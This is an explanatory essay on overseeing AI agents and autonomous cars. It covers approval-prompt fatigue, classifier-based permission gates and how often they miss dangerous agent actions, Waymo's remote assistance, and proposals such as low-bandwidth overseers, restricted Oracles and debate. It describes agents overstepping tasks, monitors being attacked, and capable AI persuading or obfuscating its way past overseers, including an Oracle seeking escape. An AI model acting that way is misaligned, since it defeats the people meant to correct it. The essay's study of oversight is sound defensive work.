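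People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without a software background approved or denied each of an assistant's 18 actions during a simulated day. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required. They had only 18 prompts to answer, all in plain language, and unwanted actions were too common for the low-prevalence effect to have much influence. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered most.

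### How much an answer reveals

At a 97% approval rate, the answer to a prompt has an entropy of 0.19 bits. At a 39% rejection rate, the answer to a plan has 0.96 bits, about five times as much. These entropies are upper limits on how much an answer can reveal about whether a command is dangerous. The actual amount is the mutual information between the two.

For an illustration, assume that 1% of commands are dangerous, and that people block 13.6% of the dangerous ones and 3% of the safe ones. Before the user answers, the uncertainty about whether a command is dangerous is 0.081 bits. The answer removes

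H(answer) − H(answer | dangerous or safe) = 0.1997 − 0.1982 = 0.0015 bits

or about 2% of it. An approval lowers the chance that the command is dangerous from 1% to 0.89%. A denial raises it to only 4.4%, because most denials are false alarms.

| For every 1,000 commands, 10 of them dangerous | Typical user | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands blocked | 1.4 | 8.9 |
| Dangerous commands allowed | 8.6 | 1.1 |
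| Safe commands blocked | 30 | 4 |
| Information about danger per answer | 0.0015 bits | 0.057 bits |

The rates in this table come from different groups. The catch rates are from the experiment with paid testers, while the 3% is the share of prompts that real users reject. The classifier's false-alarm rate of 0.4% is from an earlier version that Anthropic tested on its own employees' work. The share of dangerous commands is a guess, but if it were 10%, the user's answer would still remove only about 3% of the uncertainty.

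Fatigue matters more. After 50 prompts, when users catch 5% of dangerous commands, an answer removes only 0.00008 bits of uncertainty, because users are almost as likely to deny a safe command as a dangerous one. The same calculation for Yan's experiment gives 0.26 bits out of 0.96. An approve-or-deny button can therefore carry useful information if people have time and reason to think about their answers.

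### Letting a classifier answer

If people's answers reveal so little, an agent can get most of them from somewhere else. Anthropic's alternative to manual approval, called auto mode, sorts actions into three groups. Actions that only read or search can go ahead. So can edits to files inside the project, since the user can review these later. Everything else, including shell commands, goes to the classifier, which works in two stages:

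1. A quick yes-or-no judgment, which leans towards blocking.
2. A slower judgment with written reasoning, but only for actions that the first stage flagged.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. If it blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program hands control back to the user.

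The second stage reduces interruptions but misses more dangerous actions. In Anthropic's first tests, it cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions allowed from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

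In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested the April 2026 version. They wrote 128 requests that had a clear purpose but left the scope or risk open, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared computer cluster. Fixed rules determined which items the agent was authorised to change. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and a language model judged each one against the rules. A person who checked 50 of these judgments agreed with 44.

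| | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 actions that reached the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

Ji and colleagues chose borderline requests on purpose, so their 81% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%.

The AI safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. Anthropic has since strengthened it, and the share of attacks it missed has fallen from 12% to 7%. By November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

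Willison (2026), an independent developer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals, but notes that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Willison doubts that any classifier could stop an agent that follows ordinary-looking instructions to install a package that steals data. Willison thinks it is safer to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, which doesn't depend on anyone recognising a dangerous command.

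### Commands that don't show their effects

Some prompts don't give even a careful reader enough information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files.

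*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", a standard command for removing old build files and rebuilding a program. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project, so it might remove easily regenerated files in one folder but the source code and the project's history in another. The prompt looks the same in both cases, so a user who reads only the prompt can't tell which one they are approving.

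Their program, Caper, finds out what a command does by running it first:

1. It saves a snapshot of the sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with no network access and records the effects.
3. It condenses the record into a short report on changed files, attempts to connect to the internet, and reads of passwords or other secrets.
4. A language model compares these effects with the user's task.
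5. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

On a benchmark of 682 tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. On a second benchmark, which hides harmful behaviour inside tools with innocent names, the rates were 7.8% for Caper and 35.3% to 94.1% for the others. Caper blocked only 1% of the harmless versions of these tasks. The researchers built the second benchmark themselves, and each system ran each task only once. Caper can't undo anything that happens outside the sandbox, such as an email the agent has sent.

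Caper's reports go to a model, but a person could use the same evidence in a shorter form. In one example, Caper reduced a 165-kilobyte record to 3.4 kilobytes, which would still take nearly three minutes to read at 20 characters per second. For the rebuilding command, the single line "This will delete your source code" would be enough.

### Fewer and larger decisions

Another response is to ask the reviewer about actions in batches. If 1% of commands are dangerous and the dangers are independent, a batch of 50 contains at least one dangerous command about 40% of the time. A reviewer who expects a dangerous command in two batches out of five has more reason to look than one who expects it in one command out of 100, but they then have to find it among 50 commands. If they review the batch after the agent has run it, they must also be able to undo the damage.

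Approving a plan avoids that problem because it comes before the agent acts, and users do push back on plans. But a plan doesn't list every command, and the agent may depart from it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed an agent would follow its plan. Approving a plan therefore settles the agent's goal, but it can't replace a check on dangerous commands.

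Yan's experiment also tested two ways of asking less often. A second group saw only the ten actions that a language model passed on, which included all seven unwanted ones. A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each category, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never".

| | Every action | Model screens first | Rules set in advance |
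|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unwanted actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unwanted actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Seeing fewer prompts didn't make people stricter. Participants who set rules chose "ask" 81% of the time, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions that came up. The comparison with this group is imperfect because Yan recruited some of its members separately and because participants' rules determined which prompts they saw. Some participants may also have wanted the extra actions. In the group that saw every prompt, 88% approved a call to the airport that nobody had asked for, but only 21% approved a public post about the trip.

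Participants in the screened group approved nearly half of the unwanted actions, even though these made up seven of their ten prompts. This result is a warning for any system that asks people to review only the important cases. The prompts used the same descriptions as in the first group, but a screening system could add information it has, for example that the user never asked for any bank records.

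Giving users more options than approve or deny would also help. When a user denies a command, the agent can't tell whether to try a different command or give up the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users specify which they want.

### Designing the agent around the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that changing the prompts isn't enough, because overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Users have to pursue their own goal while judging each step as an expert would. The agent produces more than they can follow, so they take shortcuts. As they do less of the work themselves, they lose the skill they would need to step in. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that operators become less prepared for a system's failures as the system does more by itself.

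Poor approvals can also affect later models. If a company treats approval as a sign of good work and trains its models on those approvals, the models may learn to produce whatever tired people accept. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of the dangerous commands would have been marked as approved in such training data.

Mitchell and colleagues therefore want developers to design for the overseer's attention from the start. Before a high-stakes action, the agent could ask the user what assumption their approval rests on, or have them record their own view before they see its recommendation. It could also present related actions as one set of changes. Employers could require breaks, rotate reviewers, have people practise without AI, and stop rewarding sheer output.

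One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. Another objection is that clearer explanations and better logs will solve the problem. They agree that these are necessary, but say that a tired person may not read them.

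The fall in the testers' catch rate fits the claim that attention fades during a session. The evidence that people lose skill over months or years is weaker, because it comes largely from other kinds of automation and AI use, such as essay writing. The proposed remedies come mostly from research on older systems, and their combined effect on people who supervise agents is unknown. Adding extra questions to every command could also lead more users to turn the prompts off, as many already do.

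The remedies are therefore more promising when people review only a small number of serious decisions and automatic screening handles the rest. Anthropic similarly advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But a company that relies on such reviews needs to know whether they work, and it can't determine that from its approval rate.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing reviewers by planting known errors. This is much like Anthropic's experiment, and a company could repeat it with its own staff and systems. Twenty harmless fake commands, spread over several weeks, would be enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 60% from one who catches 14%. If a reviewer misses too many, the company could give them a break, other work or more training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is also workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge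 performance.

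## What happens when a driverless car asks a distant person a question?

A driverless car's software determines when to ask a person, whereas a coding agent in manual mode must stop for an approval prompt when fixed rules require it. The car can ask through remote assistance, in which a distant person gives it information or advice and the car continues to drive itself.

### How the car asks

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo's *Fleet response*, an explanation from 2024, compares the process to phoning a friend:

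1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as traffic cones in an unusual arrangement, and asks a question, such as which lane the cones close.
2. An agent looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The agent can also rewind the video.
3. The agent answers the question. In harder cases, the agent may tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path.
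4. The car compares the answer with its own data and decides whether to follow it.

More details come from letters that seven companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) writes that an Aurora driverless truck would pull over safely if nobody answered. Waymo writes that its agents don't watch the cars continuously. They wait in a shared pool, take a request, usually spend only seconds on it, and return to the pool. The car keeps working on the problem in the meantime, and in the vast majority of cases it solves it before the agent replies.

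Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives figures for February 2026. About 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The median one-way delay was about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines, so a round trip takes about a third to half a second. A reply takes seconds, so most of the wait is probably the time needed to find a free agent and for the agent to look at the scene and answer.

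All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles ask for help, but Waymo's other figures give an upper limit on how much help its cars get. Waymo's 70 agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and its cars make about 400,000 trips a week. That is an average of at most 1.8 minutes of agent time per trip, including time spent waiting for requests.

### A wrong answer in Austin

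Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a four-lane street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described what happened next in a preliminary report, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026):

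1. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth vehicle passed the bus, this one in the lane beside the Waymo car.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same.

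There was no crash. The report leaves several important questions open:

- What did the agent see? The lights and stop arms may have been clear in the video, or something may have hidden them.
- How long did the agent look, and could they have answered "I can't tell"?
- How likely did the car's software consider it that the signals were active, and how much weight did it give the answer?
- Did the passing traffic influence the car or the agent? Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, writes that it prompted the car's question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events.

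The NTSB had not published a final report by early December 2026. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, expected one to take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). The agent's answer was wrong, but the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) is inaccurate.

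Waymo's cars had also passed stopped school buses in 2025, for a different reason. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, a software update made some cars classify themselves as blocking the bus, so they drove on to get out of its way. On 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the Austin incident, Waymo finished installing a fix that makes a car stay where it is for a school bus with active signals. The fix may not help if the car relies on an agent's answer that the signals are off.

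Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator is examining whether the fix was adequate, because most of the known incidents happened after it.

The NTSB has added an incident from 25 March to its investigation. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that children were boarding the bus in that incident too. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

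### Who frames the question

The wording of the car's question limited what the agent could tell it. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions. A "No" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus, that its signals are off, or that the agent can't see any signals, which doesn't establish that it is safe to drive on.

The wording also meant that answering "No" let the car move, whereas "No" on an approval prompt stops the action. If the car had asked "May I pass this vehicle?", an agent who pressed "No" by accident would only have made it wait. Rewording the question wouldn't have helped an agent who had misread the scene, because that agent would have answered "Yes".

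One answer from a person who is sometimes wrong is weak support for a risky action. Suppose agents get this kind of question wrong 2% of the time, and passing a bus with active signals is 100 times as bad as waiting for no reason. The car should then pass only if the chance that the signals are active is below about 1%. By Bayes' rule, a "No" changes the odds that they are active as follows:

odds after = odds before × (0.02 / 0.98)

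| Chance of active signals before asking | After one "No" | After two independent "No"s |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.9% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 0.04% |
| 80% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 28% | 0.8% |

With these numbers, one "No" justifies passing only if the car's own estimate was already below about 33%. Two would be enough for estimates up to 96%, but only if the agents' errors were independent, and two agents who watch the same video may well make the same mistake.

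The Austin car's own evidence did not outweigh one wrong bit. The car may have started with a low estimate, its software may give agents' answers more weight than this example does, or it may combine the evidence in some other way.

A safer rule would let the car accept "Yes, the signals are active" at once, because an error would only delay it. After a "No", the car could ask a second agent or wait for the bus to leave. Waiting would have done little harm in Austin, since the car had no passengers.

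Letting the car choose when to ask also means that it may not ask when it needs help. Koopman, in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, warns of what can happen when a robotaxi fails to recognize a situation it can't handle. A car that doesn't detect a pedestrian won't ask about one, and Waymo's agents aren't watching for mistakes. The recall report on the 2025 incidents describes cars that wrongly determined they should move, and mentions no requests for help.

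### Advice or driving?

Waymo says its agents give advice and never drive. As evidence that the car makes the final decision, Waymo's letter describes a video in which a car waits before following a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, notes that all seven claimed their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. One incident can't show how often cars follow bad advice, and Waymo has withheld its incident logs. But it does show a gap in the companies' assurance. A car can check a proposed path against its sensors and see a cyclist in the way. It has less to check a factual answer against, because it asked when its own data left room for doubt. So the car may be good at rejecting unsafe paths and still accept a false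 statement about a bus.

Markey also asks in his report whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither seems a likely explanation. The agent was in Michigan, and the agents whom Waymo allows to work with foreign licences are in the Philippines. A typical delay of 150 milliseconds would have made little difference, because three vehicles had passed the bus after the car stopped and before it sent its question. The NTSB has not ruled out a much longer delay.

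Koopman objects to the distinction between advice and driving. *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* gives the example of an agent who tells a car the colour of a traffic light, and argues that the agent is doing part of the driving even if the car is "in charge". Waymo calls the agent's information just one additional input, and Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman imagines a shuttle on a fixed route whose only driving task is to stop and go at traffic lights. A person who told that shuttle the colour of every light would in effect be making all its driving decisions.

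This argument is convincing for questions like the one in Austin, where the answer determined whether the car moved, but less so for some other requests, such as checking whether the cabin is clean. Koopman's practical conclusion, that the car and the agent together must be safe enough, doesn't depend on the label.

Keeping the agent away from the controls has advantages, since remote driving is much more sensitive to delays, but it also prevents the agent from moving a stuck car. In March 2026, a Waymo car stopped sideways across a road in Austin during a U-turn and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer had to contact Waymo, climb in and drive the car away. The episode lasted almost three minutes, and the ambulance looked for another route. Waymo has a tool for moving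 a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February it had used it only in training.

### How many cars can one person serve?

Roboticists estimate how many machines one person can look after with a simple model called fan-out:

fan-out = time unattended / time per request + 1

The time unattended is how long a machine runs between requests. The 1 stands for the machine the person is currently helping.

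Waymo doesn't publish these times, so suppose a car runs for 30 minutes between requests and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. The fan-out is then 1,800 / 30 + 1 = 61 cars per agent. A fleet of 3,000 would keep about 49 agents busy on average, leaving 21 of the 70 free.

An agent with a fixed group of 61 cars would have no spare time, and one car would wait whenever two asked at once. A shared pool works much better because a car can ask any agent who is free. If requests arrive independently, a standard queueing formula puts the chance that a car in this example has to wait below 1%.

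A single event, such as a power failure, can make many cars ask the same question at once. In December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic, according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm.

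Suppose 600 of the 3,000 cars are in the affected city, and each now needs help after every two minutes of driving:

| | Ordinary day | Power failure |
|---|---|---|
| Time unattended | 30 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Time per request | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Fan-out | 61 cars | 5 cars |
| Agents needed for the 600 cars | 10 | 120 |

The other 2,400 cars still need about 39 agents, which leaves 31 for the city. Those 31 can keep up with only 155 of the 600 cars there. If the rest of the fleet gets its usual service, each car in the city drives for two minutes and then stands still for nearly eight.

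Even that may be optimistic, because the model treats each car separately. Stanford CIS, an internet law and policy centre at Stanford University, points out that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others. Agents may have to free particular cars first, and answering requests in the wrong order could make the delays escalate.

Waymo's fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles by November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). At February's ratio of agents to cars, a fleet that size would need about 105 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer per car because software improvements have reduced requests per mile. In the model, fewer requests mean that each car spends more time unattended, which raises the fan-out. But requests also fall when a car becomes wrongly confident, and the fan-out then rises just as much as it would if the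 car had become more capable.

Faster answers raise the fan-out too. If each request took 10 seconds instead of 30, one agent could serve 181 cars on an ordinary day, but would have a third of the time to look at each scene. Waymo measures its agents on both correctness and handling time. The model includes only handling time, so a quick wrong answer like the one in Austin would count as efficient service.

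During a power failure, an agent could confirm once that the traffic lights in a district are out, and the software could pass this on to every car there. That would avoid hundreds of repeated questions. But one wrong answer could mislead hundreds of cars, so it would be worth having several people check it.

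## Can a narrower channel make oversight safer?

The agent who answered "No" in Austin might have done better with a clearer view or more time. But a wider channel gives an AI system more ways to mislead the person who oversees it. Suppose a system can send a safety reviewer only one number, the share of tests a new program passed. The number may be false, but the system can do little else to influence the reviewer. If it can send a 5,000-word report, it can bury the failures in detail, flatter the reviewer, or argue that the failed tests don't matter. There are so many possible reports that at least one would probably win over almost any reviewer, and a very capable system might find it.

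Some researchers therefore propose narrowing the channel on purpose. Most of these proposals are theoretical, and they are meant for AI systems more capable than the people who oversee them.

### Overseers who see very little

One such proposal grew out of iterated amplification, a method for training an AI system to answer questions that are too hard for its overseer. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes the basic cycle:

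1. A person answers questions with the help of a model, which they can consult along the way.
2. Developers train the model to imitate the answers that the person and the model reached together.
3. The person answers questions with the improved model, and the cycle repeats.

In the limit, the result would resemble a huge tree of people consulting one another. Someone deciding whether an event helped cause the Great Depression might ask a second person when the event happened and a third how it affected banks.

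Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher behind this approach, discusses its main security problem in *universality and security amplification*. An "attack" is a series of messages that makes an overseer stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Adding more copies of the overseer doesn't help, because an argument that persuades one copy will persuade them all. A large tree of overseers is also more likely to encounter an attack. If one question in a million contains an attack, a tree that handles a million questions has a 63% chance of encountering at least one. The first overseer to fall for it can then pass it on to others.

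*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of overseer that people had been confusing. A high-bandwidth overseer gets between 15 minutes and a day for each input and can look at as much of it as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer may see only inputs from a small finite set, and this limit covers answers from other overseers as well as the original question. The low-bandwidth overseer can pass longer material on to others, but only without looking at it.

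How small must the set be? Christiano imagines drawing questions at random, and feels "pretty safe" relying on 10^8 of them to contain no attack but "pretty unsafe" with 10^30. Saunders treats these numbers as sizes for the set of allowed inputs and converts them into more familiar units:

| | 10^8 inputs | 10^30 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Bits | 27 | 100 |
| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |
| Words in any order, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
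| Lowercase letters in any order | 5 | 20 |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |

The figures for typical English may be too high. At 1 bit per character and 5 characters per word, 27 bits is only about 5 words and 100 bits is about 20.

Both numbers are guesses, but Christiano explains why the lower one is testable. A person who writes a question every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people produce 2 million. If they look for attacks instead of writing at random, they might find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often, so their year of work would equal 20 million to 2 billion random questions. Even at the upper rate, testing 10^30 questions would take them 5 × 10^20 years.

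The plan works only if people can break every hard question into pieces simpler than the simplest attack. Christiano measures the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

where μ(Q) is the probability that a person with no harmful intent would come up with Q when picking questions at random. This is the formula for the cost of a text in Dasher, so a question is complex if it is surprising, however short it is. "When did it happen?" is simple because it comes up in so many different inquiries. Christiano calculates that if each question splits into 16 pieces, each piece has to leave out about 5 bits of information about the original.

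Questions that are harmless on their own can still produce a harmful result when combined. For example, an overseer might split "What should I do for this user?" into "What does the user want?" and "Which action best achieves that?" Both seem innocent, but together they produce an action based on a guess about what the user wants, and the guess may be wrong.

### What a narrow view costs

If an overseer can only see 10^8 different inputs, someone could record the answer to each and replace the overseer with a lookup table. At 30 seconds per answer, this would take one person about 420 working years, so a large company could do it. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it.

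Christiano accepts the comparison but doesn't think it is fatal. A computer processor also has a small set of simple operations, and it can run any program. If the table contained the right simple steps, using it enough times might produce reasoning of any sophistication, and people could examine the table far more thoroughly than a human mind. But a processor needs programs. The equivalent here would be a way to break down tasks such as weighing a moral argument into steps that each fit in ten words, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

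A related objection is that narrow channels lose tacit knowledge. A person may translate a French sentence well without being able to explain how. If no overseer may see the whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and once the task is split finely enough, the best available advice may be to consult a dictionary. Christiano concedes this loss but thinks the system can make up for it by learning when to rely on outside help, including human translators, though outside help brings back some of the risk. Saunders observes that the AI would then no longer learn to reason directly from people, who would first have to make their reasoning explicit.

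The method might also be too weak to compete with less careful ones. Hubinger points out that if hard problems require flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce, a system trained by amplification won't solve them. This problem applies to all amplification, but an overseer who sees ten words at a time seems especially unlikely to have such insights. A developer would then have to choose between a safer system and a more useful one, and competitors might choose differently.

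High-bandwidth oversight avoids many of these problems, and Saunders thinks some version of it could have been built in 2018. Its weakness is that one corrupted overseer can corrupt the rest. But Saunders became more nervous about whether iterated amplification would work because of the complications that low-bandwidth oversight adds. Saunders also warns that people may become overconfident if they credit one system with the advantages of both versions.

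### An AI that can only choose from a list

A designer can limit what the AI may output instead of limiting everything the overseer sees. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an Oracle, an AI that can act only by answering questions. They assume the worst case, in which the Oracle is as intelligent as possible, gets its highest reward if it escapes human control, and has at least one possible answer that would lead people to release it.

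The low-bandwidth Oracle has to choose from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". The Oracle would still get more reward by escaping, but no answer on the list would let it escape. Its designers don't have to make it honest or its users immune to persuasion, as long as every answer on the list is actually safe.

Suppose the Oracle has to say which of ten companies' shares will do best next week. If r is the final rank of the company it names, it receives the reward

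(10 − r) / 9

which is 1 for the best share, 0.89 for the next and 0 for the worst. The answer carries at most 3.3 bits, too few for an argument or a threat.

These limits can fail when information adds up across answers. A hundred yes-or-no answers can carry 100 bits, the amount Christiano considers unsafe. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that the Oracle's reward depend only on its next answer, so that it gains nothing by spreading a message over many. Using several Oracles can bring the problem back. Suppose designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so answering it takes 10 bits. If they ask one Oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second, the two halves may form a dangerous message that neither Oracle could have sent alone. Splitting the answer this way is safe only if people can check and reward the first half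 before they ask for the second.

The list rules out much of what makes an AI useful. The Oracle can't explain its choice, correct a badly worded question, or suggest an eleventh company. Armstrong and O'Rourke find a way to ask some open-ended questions, such as which research project to fund. The users fund the Oracle's choice along with another project picked at random, and reward the Oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. But the comparison can take years and costs a second grant.

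A short answer can also change the outcome it predicts. If people ask whether a bank will fail this week and publish a "yes", customers may withdraw their money and make it true. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, a company's profit is 70% of what it would have been without a prediction, plus 60% of whatever the Oracle predicts. If the profit would have been 6, an Oracle that predicts 6 is wrong, because the profit rises to 7.8. An Oracle that predicts 10.5 is exactly right:

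0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5

Making an Oracle choose from a list doesn't remove its incentive to influence readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke instead propose hiding a few answers at random and rewarding the Oracle only for those, after an automatic system has compared them with what happened. This removes the incentive, so the answers can be any length. But the Oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read the answer, and the method works only for questions that an automatic system can score.

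### Getting a lot from a small judgment

Debate lets the AI systems say a great deal but tries to reduce what the overseer has to judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a version in which two AI systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and developers train both systems to win.

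Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the point on which the debate ends, rather than compare all the merits of Alaska and Bali. The method relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

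If the question is how many primes lie below a million, that point can shrink to a single number. The correct count is 78,498. Suppose Alice says 78,500. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice divides it again, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge checks whether that number is prime and whether Alice's sums add up. This is the halving method from the search through 1,000 options, except that Bob chooses which half to keep.

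Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how many bits a judge has to read. Alice writes out every step of a computation, where each step combines two bits into one. Bob points to a step he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ s bits if there are s steps, and then the step's result and its two inputs:

log₂ s + 3 bits

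For a million steps, that is 23 bits, which would fit within Christiano's safe limit. For a billion steps, it is 33 bits. The result covers PSPACE, the class of all problems that this kind of debate can solve efficiently. PSPACE includes perfect play in games such as Go when the number of moves is limited.

In these proofs, the judge reads a single step without error and the honest debater always finds the mistake. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) likewise models human judgment as yes-or-no answers to debaters' queries, and aims to use as few queries as possible. Real arguments seldom divide so neatly into steps that can be checked separately. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that experiments in 2020 revealed a problem of "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater builds a chain of reasoning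 so long and complicated that an honest opponent can't refute it briefly. Reading only the disputed step doesn't help the judge if nobody can tell which step to dispute.

### Six pixels

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. Two debating programs saw the whole picture, and the judge, also a program, saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater had to name the right digit and the other a wrong one. They then took turns revealing single pixels, four or six in total, and could not lie about a pixel's value. The judge had learned to recognise digits from the same number of randomly chosen pixels.

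| Judge's accuracy | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, with claims fixed in advance | 85.2% | 88.9% |
| Debate, with the liar free to change its claim | 59.7% | 74.4% |

The results in the middle row are the best known, but part of the gain comes from an easier task. The judge chose among ten digits when the pixels were random but only between two when the claims were fixed, though the liar could pick whichever wrong digit worked best. The last row is a fairer comparison because the judge chose among all ten, and debate still added 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 with six. The experiment showed that a well-informed opponent can make a narrow channel more informative, but it couldn't show how people would judge an argument in words.

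The researchers also played an informal game with people, in which each debater could talk freely but reveal only one pixel of a photo of a cat or dog. They found it very hard to lie, because every lie had to fit the surrounding details. They left a formal experiment to others.

### Debates with human judges

The first larger studies used questions about short stories, and their results disagreed. Short debates didn't significantly help judges who had limited time to read the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues found that debate did help when judges couldn't read the story, could question the debaters, and could decide when to stop. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from the passages debaters quoted rather than the contest between them.

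Two newer studies compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about the disease. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic.

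| Correct judgments, before and after | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

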